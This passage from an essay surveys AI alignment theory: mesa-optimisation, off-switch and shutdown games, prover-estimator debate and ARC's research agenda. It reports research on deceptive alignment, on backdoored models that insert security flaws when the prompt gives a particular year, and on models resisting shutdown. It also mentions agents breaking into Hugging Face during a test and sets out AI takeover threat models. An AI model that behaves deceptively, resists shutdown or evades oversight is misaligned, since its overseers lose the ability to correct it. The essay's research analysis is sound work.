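MIRI also supported the research for a paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well. It may sometimes produce a network that is also an optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Nobody chooses that network's objective directly.

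Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second goal skilfully navigates to the furniture. The inner alignment problem is getting the network's own objective to match the training objective, while the outer alignment problem is getting the training objective to match what people intended.

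In the worst case, deceptive alignment, a network that has a different goal and understands how it is being trained might pursue the training objective for as long as that serves its own goal. Developers could then learn nothing about its later behaviour from its good behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues cautioned that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

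Experimenters have tested both ideas. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, as in the red-door example. In the 2024 experiments at Anthropic, Hubinger and his colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

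Neither experiment confirms the whole theory. The game-playing agents may have learned a set of habits without any internal search. The Anthropic researchers planted the deception themselves, so their experiment shows that deception can survive training but not how often training would create it.

Singular learning theory is also about what training favours. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it as a branch of statistics, without alignment in mind. Daniel Murfet and his students at Melbourne, and later Timaeus, applied it to neural networks. The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour.

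A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows why this matters. If its error is (*ab*)², every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 has zero error. A second model, with error *a*² + *b*², has zero error only when *a* = *b* = 0. For parameters picked at random between −1 and 1, the chance of an error below 0.0001 is about 5.6 per cent for the first model and 0.008 per cent for the second, a ratio of roughly 700. As the permitted error shrinks, the share of settings within it falls roughly as that error to the power λ, Watanabe's learning coefficient, which is ½ for the first model and 1 for the second.

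For a Bayesian learner with *n* examples, regions of parameter settings compete on

*nL* + λ ln *n*

where *L* is the region's average error per example. The region with the lowest total wins. Take a crude solution with *L* = 0.10 and λ = 2, and an intricate one with *L* = 0.05 and λ = 10. With 500 examples the crude one wins, and at about 1,100 the intricate one overtakes it. A learner can thus change its solution quite suddenly as data accumulate, and Timaeus looks for such stages in the training of real networks.

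The formula applies to Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by gradient descent, so only experiments can show how well it carries over. Resolution's founders, who include Murfet, describe their own agenda as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory to applications in models with billions of parameters. They expect the theory to help show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

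### Letting people switch the machine off

At Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues worked on systems that have to learn what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The robot has to learn this from the person's actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed to solve such games by an exponential factor. In its solutions to larger problems, the simulated person chose actions that would teach the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

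The best-known result from this programme comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has three choices. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

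| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by letting the person decide, even though it has no rule telling it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result answers the off-switch argument from the beginning of this subject, in which a system with a fixed goal gained by disabling its switch.

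But people make mistakes. If the person picks the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which stays above zero until the person is wrong 43 per cent of the time. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, acting without asking is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so the robot does better not to defer to a person who is wrong more than about one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

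Neth (2025) argued in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the assumptions are too strong even for a competent adult. In his version of an example from Russell, Rob is an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she will refuse in the one case in ten where she dislikes the hotel.

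Asking is better by only half a point, and any chance of mishearing the answer reduces that advantage. If Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob should book without asking once it expects to mishear her more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. The incentive to defer shrinks from large to almost nothing as the system becomes more confident, so it gives least protection against a system that is confident and wrong.

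Neth also doubts that AI systems will always choose to learn what people prefer. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good assumed an agent that maximises average utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. Some agents with imprecise probabilities may refuse it too, so the off-switch result would need a new proof for infra-Bayesian agents. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that gives some probability to updating wrongly will sometimes have reason to refuse free information.

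*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues at CHAI, drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI system knows. In the paper's example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code has a payoff of 0.

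| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives them 1 overall. They get 1.75 if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other code. The best plan here is therefore for the assistant to sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same thing.

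If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would choose correctly every time and they would average 2. Full communication thus removes the problem, but Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, led the assistant to defer less. This objection is relevant to the systems people worry about most, since a very capable system would probably know many things its operators don't.

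Other theorists have used the off-switch work more than experimenters have. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that if the person is imperfect, a robot that isn't uncertain will disable the switch.

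*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a repair for the version with private information. The agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority, beginning with deference and ending with the task. The paper's longer-run guarantee assumes that training installs all five goals with only small errors, so it leaves the inner alignment problem unsolved.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, looked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His approach didn't rely on the agent wanting to please people. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*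 (2026) lists six assumptions behind this argument. They include the assumptions that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available, that its preferences are transitive, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its last decision.

Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that can't rank every pair of outcomes. It has preferences between two runs of the same length, but none between a short run and a long one. Suppose an agent will complete one task if someone presses the button after an hour, and four if it runs for two hours. The agent could lower the chance of a press from 50 per cent to 10 per cent by obstructing the button, but it would then have time for only three tasks in a full run.

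An ordinary agent obstructs the shutdown button because doing so raises its average from 2.5 tasks to 2.8. Thornley's agent instead compares runs of the same length. In short runs the two plans tie at one task, and in long runs leaving the button alone yields four tasks rather than three, so the agent leaves it alone. This works only if every option leaves some chance of both a short run and a long run. If obstruction made a press impossible, that plan would have no short run to compare.

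Thornley and his collaborators have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly like this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines his three requirements with a Berkeley-style game. Language models are harder because nobody knows whether their behaviour fits any stable set of preferences, complete or incomplete.

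### Debate: theory from a company and a government

While at OpenAI, Beth Barnes found a problem with debate between AI systems in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even though both know the argument contains a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents rules designed to deal with this. Jonah Brown-Cohen and his coauthor Georgios Piliouras work at Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving was at UK AISI.

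One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. A human judge checks at each stage whether the new probabilities fit the previous one, and in the last round judges a small claim directly. A prover that has hidden a flaw it can't locate also can't identify which probability is wrong, so on average it gains nothing by challenging any of them.

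An honest prover wins only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts don't become large errors about the whole. A proof with 20 steps that must all hold isn't stable, because an estimator that gives each step a probability of 95 per cent and treats the steps as independent will give the conclusion only 36 per cent. An argument that needs any two of three independent pieces of evidence is stable, because giving each piece 90 per cent makes the conclusion 97 per cent likely. If a true claim has no stable argument, the rules reject it, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

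This team had several advantages over Kosoy and Thornley. Irving had helped invent AI debate in 2018, so the new rules built on work that companies already knew. Brown-Cohen had also worked on a DeepMind study in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. The theory was also part of a larger plan. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among four things needed to argue that an AI system is safe, and the gaps in that argument became part of the institute's research agenda.

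UK AISI could then publish the remaining problems and offer outsiders money to work on them. One basic problem is how to construct an efficient estimator quickly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such an estimator exists, but their construction takes exponential time. The institute's researchers suspect that exponential time is unavoidable in general, and asked for a proof or for natural assumptions under which a faster method works.

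Although the team had good theorists at a company and a government institute, it also needed outsiders to check its proof. The first version of the main theorem, from June 2025, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the technical work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum. In response, Barnes praised the work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the stability condition excludes every argument in which errors accumulate. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and was more excited about experiments than about further pure theory.

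The authors show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but a judge may be unable to tell whether evidence is independent. If all three pieces in the example came from one source, the conclusion would be only 90 per cent likely. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, formalises this weakness, which the authors had already flagged. The post's author asked for someone to check the post.

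In *When Debate Fails*, two Harvard students, Guan and Hou, ran what they call the first end-to-end experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still ran into misaligned incentives. One small experiment can't show whether the rules or the training failed, but most of the six outside works have not been tested this way on language models.

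### What has reached the companies

The strongest evidence against the theory's influence comes from professional theorists. In their 2026 announcement, the founders of Resolution wrote that no existing nonprofit pursuing alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They were arguing for a large new organisation, so they had a reason to stress the limits of small ones. But several of them came from Timaeus and were conceding this about their own group.

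| Work | Later theory | Experiments | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Yes | None of practical size | No known change |
| Learned optimisation | Yes, and its terms are now standard | Game-playing agents and language models | Some testing at Anthropic |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game | Yes, a long series | Small simulated problems | No known change |
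| Infra-Bayesianism | Yes, including outside alignment forums | Early claims for 2026 agents | No known change |
| Singular learning theory | Yes | Neural networks, some of them large | No known change |
| Thornley's shutdown work | Yes | Small simulated agents | No known change |
| Prover-estimator debate | Yes | One small study with a language model | No known change |

Arb Research lists Hubinger as the head of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose name describes the kind of work the 2019 paper called for. But he brought the idea with him, and nobody can say whether Anthropic would have tested for deception without it. The paper has had less effect on ordinary training. Arb Research lists the absence of mesa-optimisers among the assumptions behind iterative alignment, the industry's main approach.

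The Berkeley programme competed directly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. RLHF is the main way companies learn what people want. Irving helped to establish it at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he could try it on the companies' own models. Supporters of the Berkeley approach argue that it is better in principle because one system would both learn and act, and so could ask a question when it was unsure. They have not yet shown that it works on a large language model.

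Companies have begun to study shutdown, though it isn't clear that they need the theory to do so. In 2025 two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, published a study of whether models resist shutdown because of self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. If unclear instructions are often to blame, better wording would help with today's models, and Thornley's theorems would matter mainly for later systems that plan more coherently. Arb Research's online review lists six research agendas on the difficulty of keeping AI systems correctable and 29 on goals that fail to carry over from training.

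Companies don't publish everything, so they may use some of this theory without saying so. Age doesn't explain much of the difference in use. Logical induction is as old as the off-switch game and three years older than the paper on learned optimisation, yet it has been used least in experiments. An experimenter can turn the red door example into a video game in a few weeks, but a logical inductor is too slow to run on anything interesting.

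## Could these settings carry a meaningful share of the field's theory?

A "meaningful share" could mean a share of the people who do theory, of the original ideas, or of the ideas that companies use. These shares can differ a lot, because the number of people working on theory doesn't determine how many original ideas they have or whether companies use them.

Independent researchers, small nonprofits and university groups may already account for a large share of the field's theorists. They have a few dozen, and nobody seems to have counted the theorists inside the companies. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four companies, so about 8 per cent of those staff would have to be theorists to match the 31 in the generous reading of McAleese's table. That is possible, though most alignment work in industry is experimental. Resolution complicates the count because it is outside the companies but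 won't be small.

A few theorists can produce a large share of the field's original ideas if they have time to think and colleagues who can tell them when they are wrong. Measuring that share would mean tracing each idea to where it began, which is hard because people move between organizations. In 2016, Paul Christiano published his argument for working on "prosaic" alignment, meaning the alignment of AI built with roughly existing methods. He then led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Anyone counting would have to decide which of his ideas to credit to OpenAI.

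Outside groups will find it hardest to supply a share of the ideas that AI companies use. That requires a method that works on networks as large as the ones companies train, at a price they will pay, and a team inside a company that wants to use it. Resolution's founders admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has managed this yet.

A company can also hire a theorist without using the theory. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before taking up agent foundations, argues in *What just happened?* that OpenAI's later engineering had little to do with debate or with Christiano's own early proposal, iterated amplification, which would combine many copies of a safe system into a more capable one. Instead, he says, OpenAI trained language models on human feedback, mostly to make them perform better.

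### Why prepare a backup now?

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wants to have a method ready in case the present ones fail. His argument doesn't require theorists to win a large share of anything today.

He starts from how developers train AI agents, rewarding success and penalising bad behaviour. A system may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour, and a powerful system of this kind might escape human control so that it could cheat without being caught. A deceptively aligned system, with ambitious goals of its own, could be harder to spot because training based only on behaviour would reward it.

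By a breakdown of existing methods, to which he gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance, Christiano means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He thinks the three main kinds of alignment research could all fail in the same situation:

- Research on how models generalise helps only if the result depends on details of training that developers can afford to change. If very capable models learn to game their training whatever the details, every version of this work fails.
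- Monitoring and control stop working once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out to them.
- Detecting misalignment is useful if developers can respond to it. They could put more effort into the other two kinds of work, which may have reached their limits, or they could slow down. Christiano thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

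The correlation matters a great deal. Suppose ten projects each have a 70 per cent chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is about six in a million. If they all depend on the same unknown fact about how models generalise, that probability is 30 per cent, and adding an eleventh project of the same kind doesn't lower it. A project that doesn't depend on that fact could be worth more than the eleventh even if it is much less likely to work. Christiano claims that ARC's methods would probably still work if training always produced systems that game the training.

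Christiano also thinks there is little to gain by waiting to see how the present methods fail. He thinks his 2016 description of future AI fits 2026 well, and he expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman systems. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thinks a system that tried to take over the US government would be doing the same sort of thing with more ability, so the later failure would teach theorists little they can't learn now.

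He writes in a footnote that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" for the most promising new methods. By that standard, a few dozen people could be enough if they work on the right problems.

### Do Christiano's numbers add up?

ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that if training can produce a capable network, a similar search can explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not.

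He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. ARC would need to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and those explanations would have to answer questions that sampling can't. It would also have to finish before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the riskier bet has a 40 per cent chance of being right, 10 per cent overall means that ARC finishes in time in about a quarter of the cases where the bet is right.

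Christiano then estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2 per cent of the original risk. If the whole reduction came from the 10 per cent chance of success, success would have to lower the risk by 4 percentage points, from 20 per cent to 16 per cent.

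He says success would cut the risk "by a lot", which sounds like more than 4 points. If success halved the risk, a 10 per cent chance of success would cut it by a full point on average, more than twice his figure. He probably doesn't credit ARC's present work with the whole 10 per cent, since someone might make the same discovery without it. If success halves the risk, ARC's work now has to raise the chance of success by 4 points, say from 6 per cent to 10, to give his answer. His figures are therefore consistent and, if anything, cautious, as long as one accepts the 10 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent and ARC's contribution shrank in proportion, the gain would be 0.04 points.

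His more recent estimates make timing look like a bigger problem. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He described these as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. If the total risk is 20 per cent, as in his example, a method that ARC finished in the fourth year could affect only the last 5 percentage points.

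On the other hand, ARC may learn within 6 to 12 months if its bet is wrong, and by Christiano's estimates only about 4 of the 15 points fall in the first year. ARC's staff would then still have time to work on something else, unlike most theorists whose agendas fail.

Christiano also says that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC's, some would succeed. The 31 theorists in the generous count would make about eight groups of ARC's size. If each group had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 57 per cent. But he doesn't claim that the other groups are as promising as ARC, and several of them study agents in the abstract and don't yet have a plan to apply their results to a trained network.

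### Is alignment a problem for experimenters?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, argued in 2023 that this kind of work was unlikely to help. He thought far too few people worked on alignment, perhaps 300 compared with 100,000 in machine learning, but he wanted to recruit excellent machine-learning researchers rather than more theorists.

Although he respected Christiano, he was very sceptical of ARC's heuristic arguments, which he saw as an attempt to solve alignment with overly elaborate mathematics. Nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often from crude tricks that happened to work, and he expected alignment to go the same way. He was even more doubtful about MIRI and independent researchers, because he didn't believe anyone could solve alignment through abstract work, on decision theory and similar subjects, that was cut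 off from real AI systems.

Aschenbrenner was also unimpressed by the companies' plan, which was to extend training on human feedback as far as it would go, then use AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. He called it the closest thing to a real plan but thought it should be a fallback. He preferred to work out which methods might still work when people can't judge a system's answers, then test them on current models. His example was a method for detecting, without human labels, whether a model is being honest. The first of those steps is conceptual work, so his objection is mainly to theorists who never test their ideas.

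ARC has since moved somewhat towards his position by testing its estimates against sampling. But he was talking about how to align working systems, and ARC still struggles to explain even tiny trained networks. His prediction that experimenters will learn how to align working systems first has not been refuted. The argument is largely over for MIRI because its leaders gave up on the research themselves, though they didn't conclude that experiments would do better.

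Ngo's *What just happened?* offers a different reply. He thinks both MIRI and Christiano treated a theory of intelligence as mainly useful for building a safe AI from scratch. On that view, the theory is worthless once companies have built powerful systems without it. But theorists could also use it to align the neural networks that companies build, which is how Ngo describes his own interest in agent foundations. This makes the research relevant to present systems in principle, though he would still have to show how a theorem about agents constrains a particular network.

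### Does intelligence have simple laws?

In 2026 Ngo published a critical history of the alignment field, arguing that most of it no longer aims at deep scientific understanding. He made an exception for agent foundations and allowed that some interpretability research might also qualify. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since agent foundations is now his own subject, but he had been dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

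One of the people who disagreed with him helped to create agent foundations and found the main result behind a well-known paper on programs that cooperate because each can prove that the other will. He doesn't think the field has much to do with aligning the AI systems that companies are building now. He considers it a very enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy, and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves funding. His view deserves some weight because he has no obvious reason to run down his own work, but others who know the field equally well, such as Kosoy, disagree.

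Another reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics. This reader argued that any such theory would have to simplify so much that it described nothing real, and that studying the human brain would be more useful.

Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, about life before Darwin and about calculation before Turing. A subject that looks messy because nobody understands it is hard to distinguish from one that really is messy, and he argued that in many fields, though not all, it would have been a terrible mistake to assume the mess was real. The argument shows that a simple theory of intelligence is possible, but it relies on famous successes and leaves out the many forgotten scholars who looked for simple laws in subjects that turned out not to have any.

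Readers also discussed whether theory or machines come first. One pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, and that early engines gave scientists something to measure. Another answered that James Watt's separate condenser, which made his engine so efficient, depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat. But Black worked mainly by experiment, so the example fits Aschenbrenner's mixed procedure at least as well as it fits pure theory.

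People on opposite sides agreed about which ideas were promising. A reader who thought technical safety research had gone surprisingly well named four lines of work that seemed real: computational mechanics, singular learning theory, the beginnings of a game theory for many agents, and work that uses causal diagrams to define an agent. Ngo liked them too. He pointed out that none requires hands-on work with language models, and said he would count at least the last two as agent foundations.

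Simplex, Timaeus and Conitzer's lab work on the first three. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that the outside groups' share of original ideas is much larger than their share of staff or money. The same reader added that none of the four was ready to use in real AI systems.

Ngo partly blames funders for the small size of agent foundations. By his figures, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI, about 9 per cent of the total. One of Open Philanthropy's reasons was that few AI researchers supported MIRI's approach. Ngo thinks this let people who didn't yet take the danger from AI seriously decide which research into it was worthwhile. More money might have kept more theorists in the field, but it probably wouldn't have saved MIRI's programme, which ended while MIRI had plenty of money.

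A theory that explained intelligence well might also help companies build more capable systems. A reader asked Ngo for an insight from agent foundations that would help alignment without also helping capabilities, and a commenter on Christiano's post raised a similar worry about ARC. If ARC could find a compact explanation of how a network does something clever, an engineer could perhaps use it to build a more efficient network that does the same. Ngo has some intuitions about why theory would help alignment more than capabilities, but he admits that his argument still has a gap.

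### Would better use of existing methods do more good?

Christiano himself gave one of the main arguments against working at ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that current AI systems are far from the limits of existing methods. He thinks it fairly likely that those methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, and that an AI takes over anyway because people apply them badly. He said technically minded people should, by default, try to reduce that risk.

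Suppose, for example, that existing methods break down in a quarter of possible futures and that 40 per cent of those futures end in a takeover. In the rest, poor implementation leads to a takeover about 13 per cent of the time. Each group then contributes about 10 percentage points to a total takeover risk of about 20 per cent.

If 500 people work on improving existing methods and 31 theorists work on a replacement, each of the 500 has a fiftieth of a point to work on and each theorist has about a third of a point. One more person would then do more good working on theory unless progress there is more than 16 times as hard. It may well be, because developers can use a better way of monitoring AI agents immediately, whereas someone has to turn a new theory into a working method first. The example assumes all 31 theorists are working on a replacement, which is generous.

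One reader, who saw most alignment work as ordinary reinforcement learning, thought Christiano was too optimistic about existing methods and argued that none has a real chance of working on much stronger systems. As far as he could tell, models from different companies had been involved in recent hacking incidents at similar rates, although the companies invest very different amounts in alignment. If he is right, the 20 to 30 per cent is much too low and the case for new methods is stronger than Christiano makes it. Christiano gives existing methods better odds but didn't think the difference was worth arguing about there.

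### Access to models

Theorists can do a lot without a company's help. ARC's estimators need a network's weights, and anyone can download the weights of open models. An entrant in ARC's public contest claimed, in a comment on Christiano's post, to have analysed a model with 72 billion parameters on a workstation with two consumer graphics cards.

The same commenter claimed to have fully explained the 432-parameter network, which ARC had been unable to do. The commenter offered as evidence a summary written by Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and kept the code private because others might misuse it, but said ARC's staff could see it. Christiano had just written that explaining networks like this one would be a huge milestone for ARC, and that he didn't think any existing interpretability method could do it. The claim may be true, but checking it would take ARC's staff time, and if AI systems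 make such claims easy to write, a group of a few people will soon have more of them than it can check.

ARC will eventually need a frontier AI company's cooperation, because its full plan requires access to a model's training, and only the developer of a frontier model can allow that. ARC could therefore complete its theory and test it on open models, and still have none of its ideas in use.

Christiano gained some influence inside one of these companies in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models in his government job. He can press for better safety practices, but his oversight role doesn't give ARC's researchers access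 to OpenAI's models. The best-known advocate of ambitious theory outside the companies now helps govern one of them, and he has another demand on his time during the six months he had set aside mainly for ARC's research.

### Pay and numbers

Pay differs among the outside settings, as well as between them and the companies. Around the start of 2022, ARC advertised researcher salaries of $150,000 to $400,000. The top of that range is more than four times what Wentworth expected to make as an independent researcher in 2021.

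There are so few theorists that a single donor could pay all of them well. At $400,000 each, the top of ARC's old range, 31 people would cost $12.4 million a year, and Resolution's $108 million would cover that for almost nine years. Such salaries might persuade some theorists to stay out of the companies, but they wouldn't produce additional experienced theorists in the time Christiano thinks is left. To raise their share of the field's theorists, groups outside the companies would have to recruit mostly from the companies or from neighbouring subjects such as physics.

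### When machines do the mathematics

AI systems that prove theorems could make a small group much more productive, and the Alignment Research Center is trying to take advantage of this. It previously only invited expressions of interest from automation engineers, with no date for hiring one. It is now looking for an automation lead, whose job includes getting access to models.

OpenAI is well ahead. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. OpenAI's own researchers could presumably already use a system that ARC couldn't buy. If outsiders get each model six months after the company's staff, ARC will be six months behind throughout the period in which it hopes to learn whether its bet is right.

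This matters most for well-posed problems, such as finding a faster way to estimate a network's average output. A company that cared about ARC's benchmark could use a stronger model on it and might quickly overtake ARC. That would reduce ARC's share of the ideas, but it would be good for alignment, and Christiano would presumably welcome it.

Machines are less help with choosing the problem, as past mistakes by theorists outside the companies, and at DeepMind and UK AISI, illustrate. A proof checker would have rejected the first version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate and the faulty proof sketch that Wentworth withdrew. A strong theorem prover might have refuted Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture about tanh networks as they stated it, prompting them to fix it. But Harms's formula for corrigibility contained no false step. It rewarded the wrong behaviour, and a machine would have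 found that only if somebody had thought to ask which AI scores highest under the formula.

People also have to read what the machines produce. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem is useful for understanding AI. If that takes a week per paper, reading 722 papers would occupy all 31 theorists for more than five months.

Outside theorists may therefore keep an advantage in deciding what to prove as long as AI systems remain worse at conceptual work than at mathematics. Christiano's forecast for the full automation of AI research, which would presumably include that decision, ranges from several months to several years.
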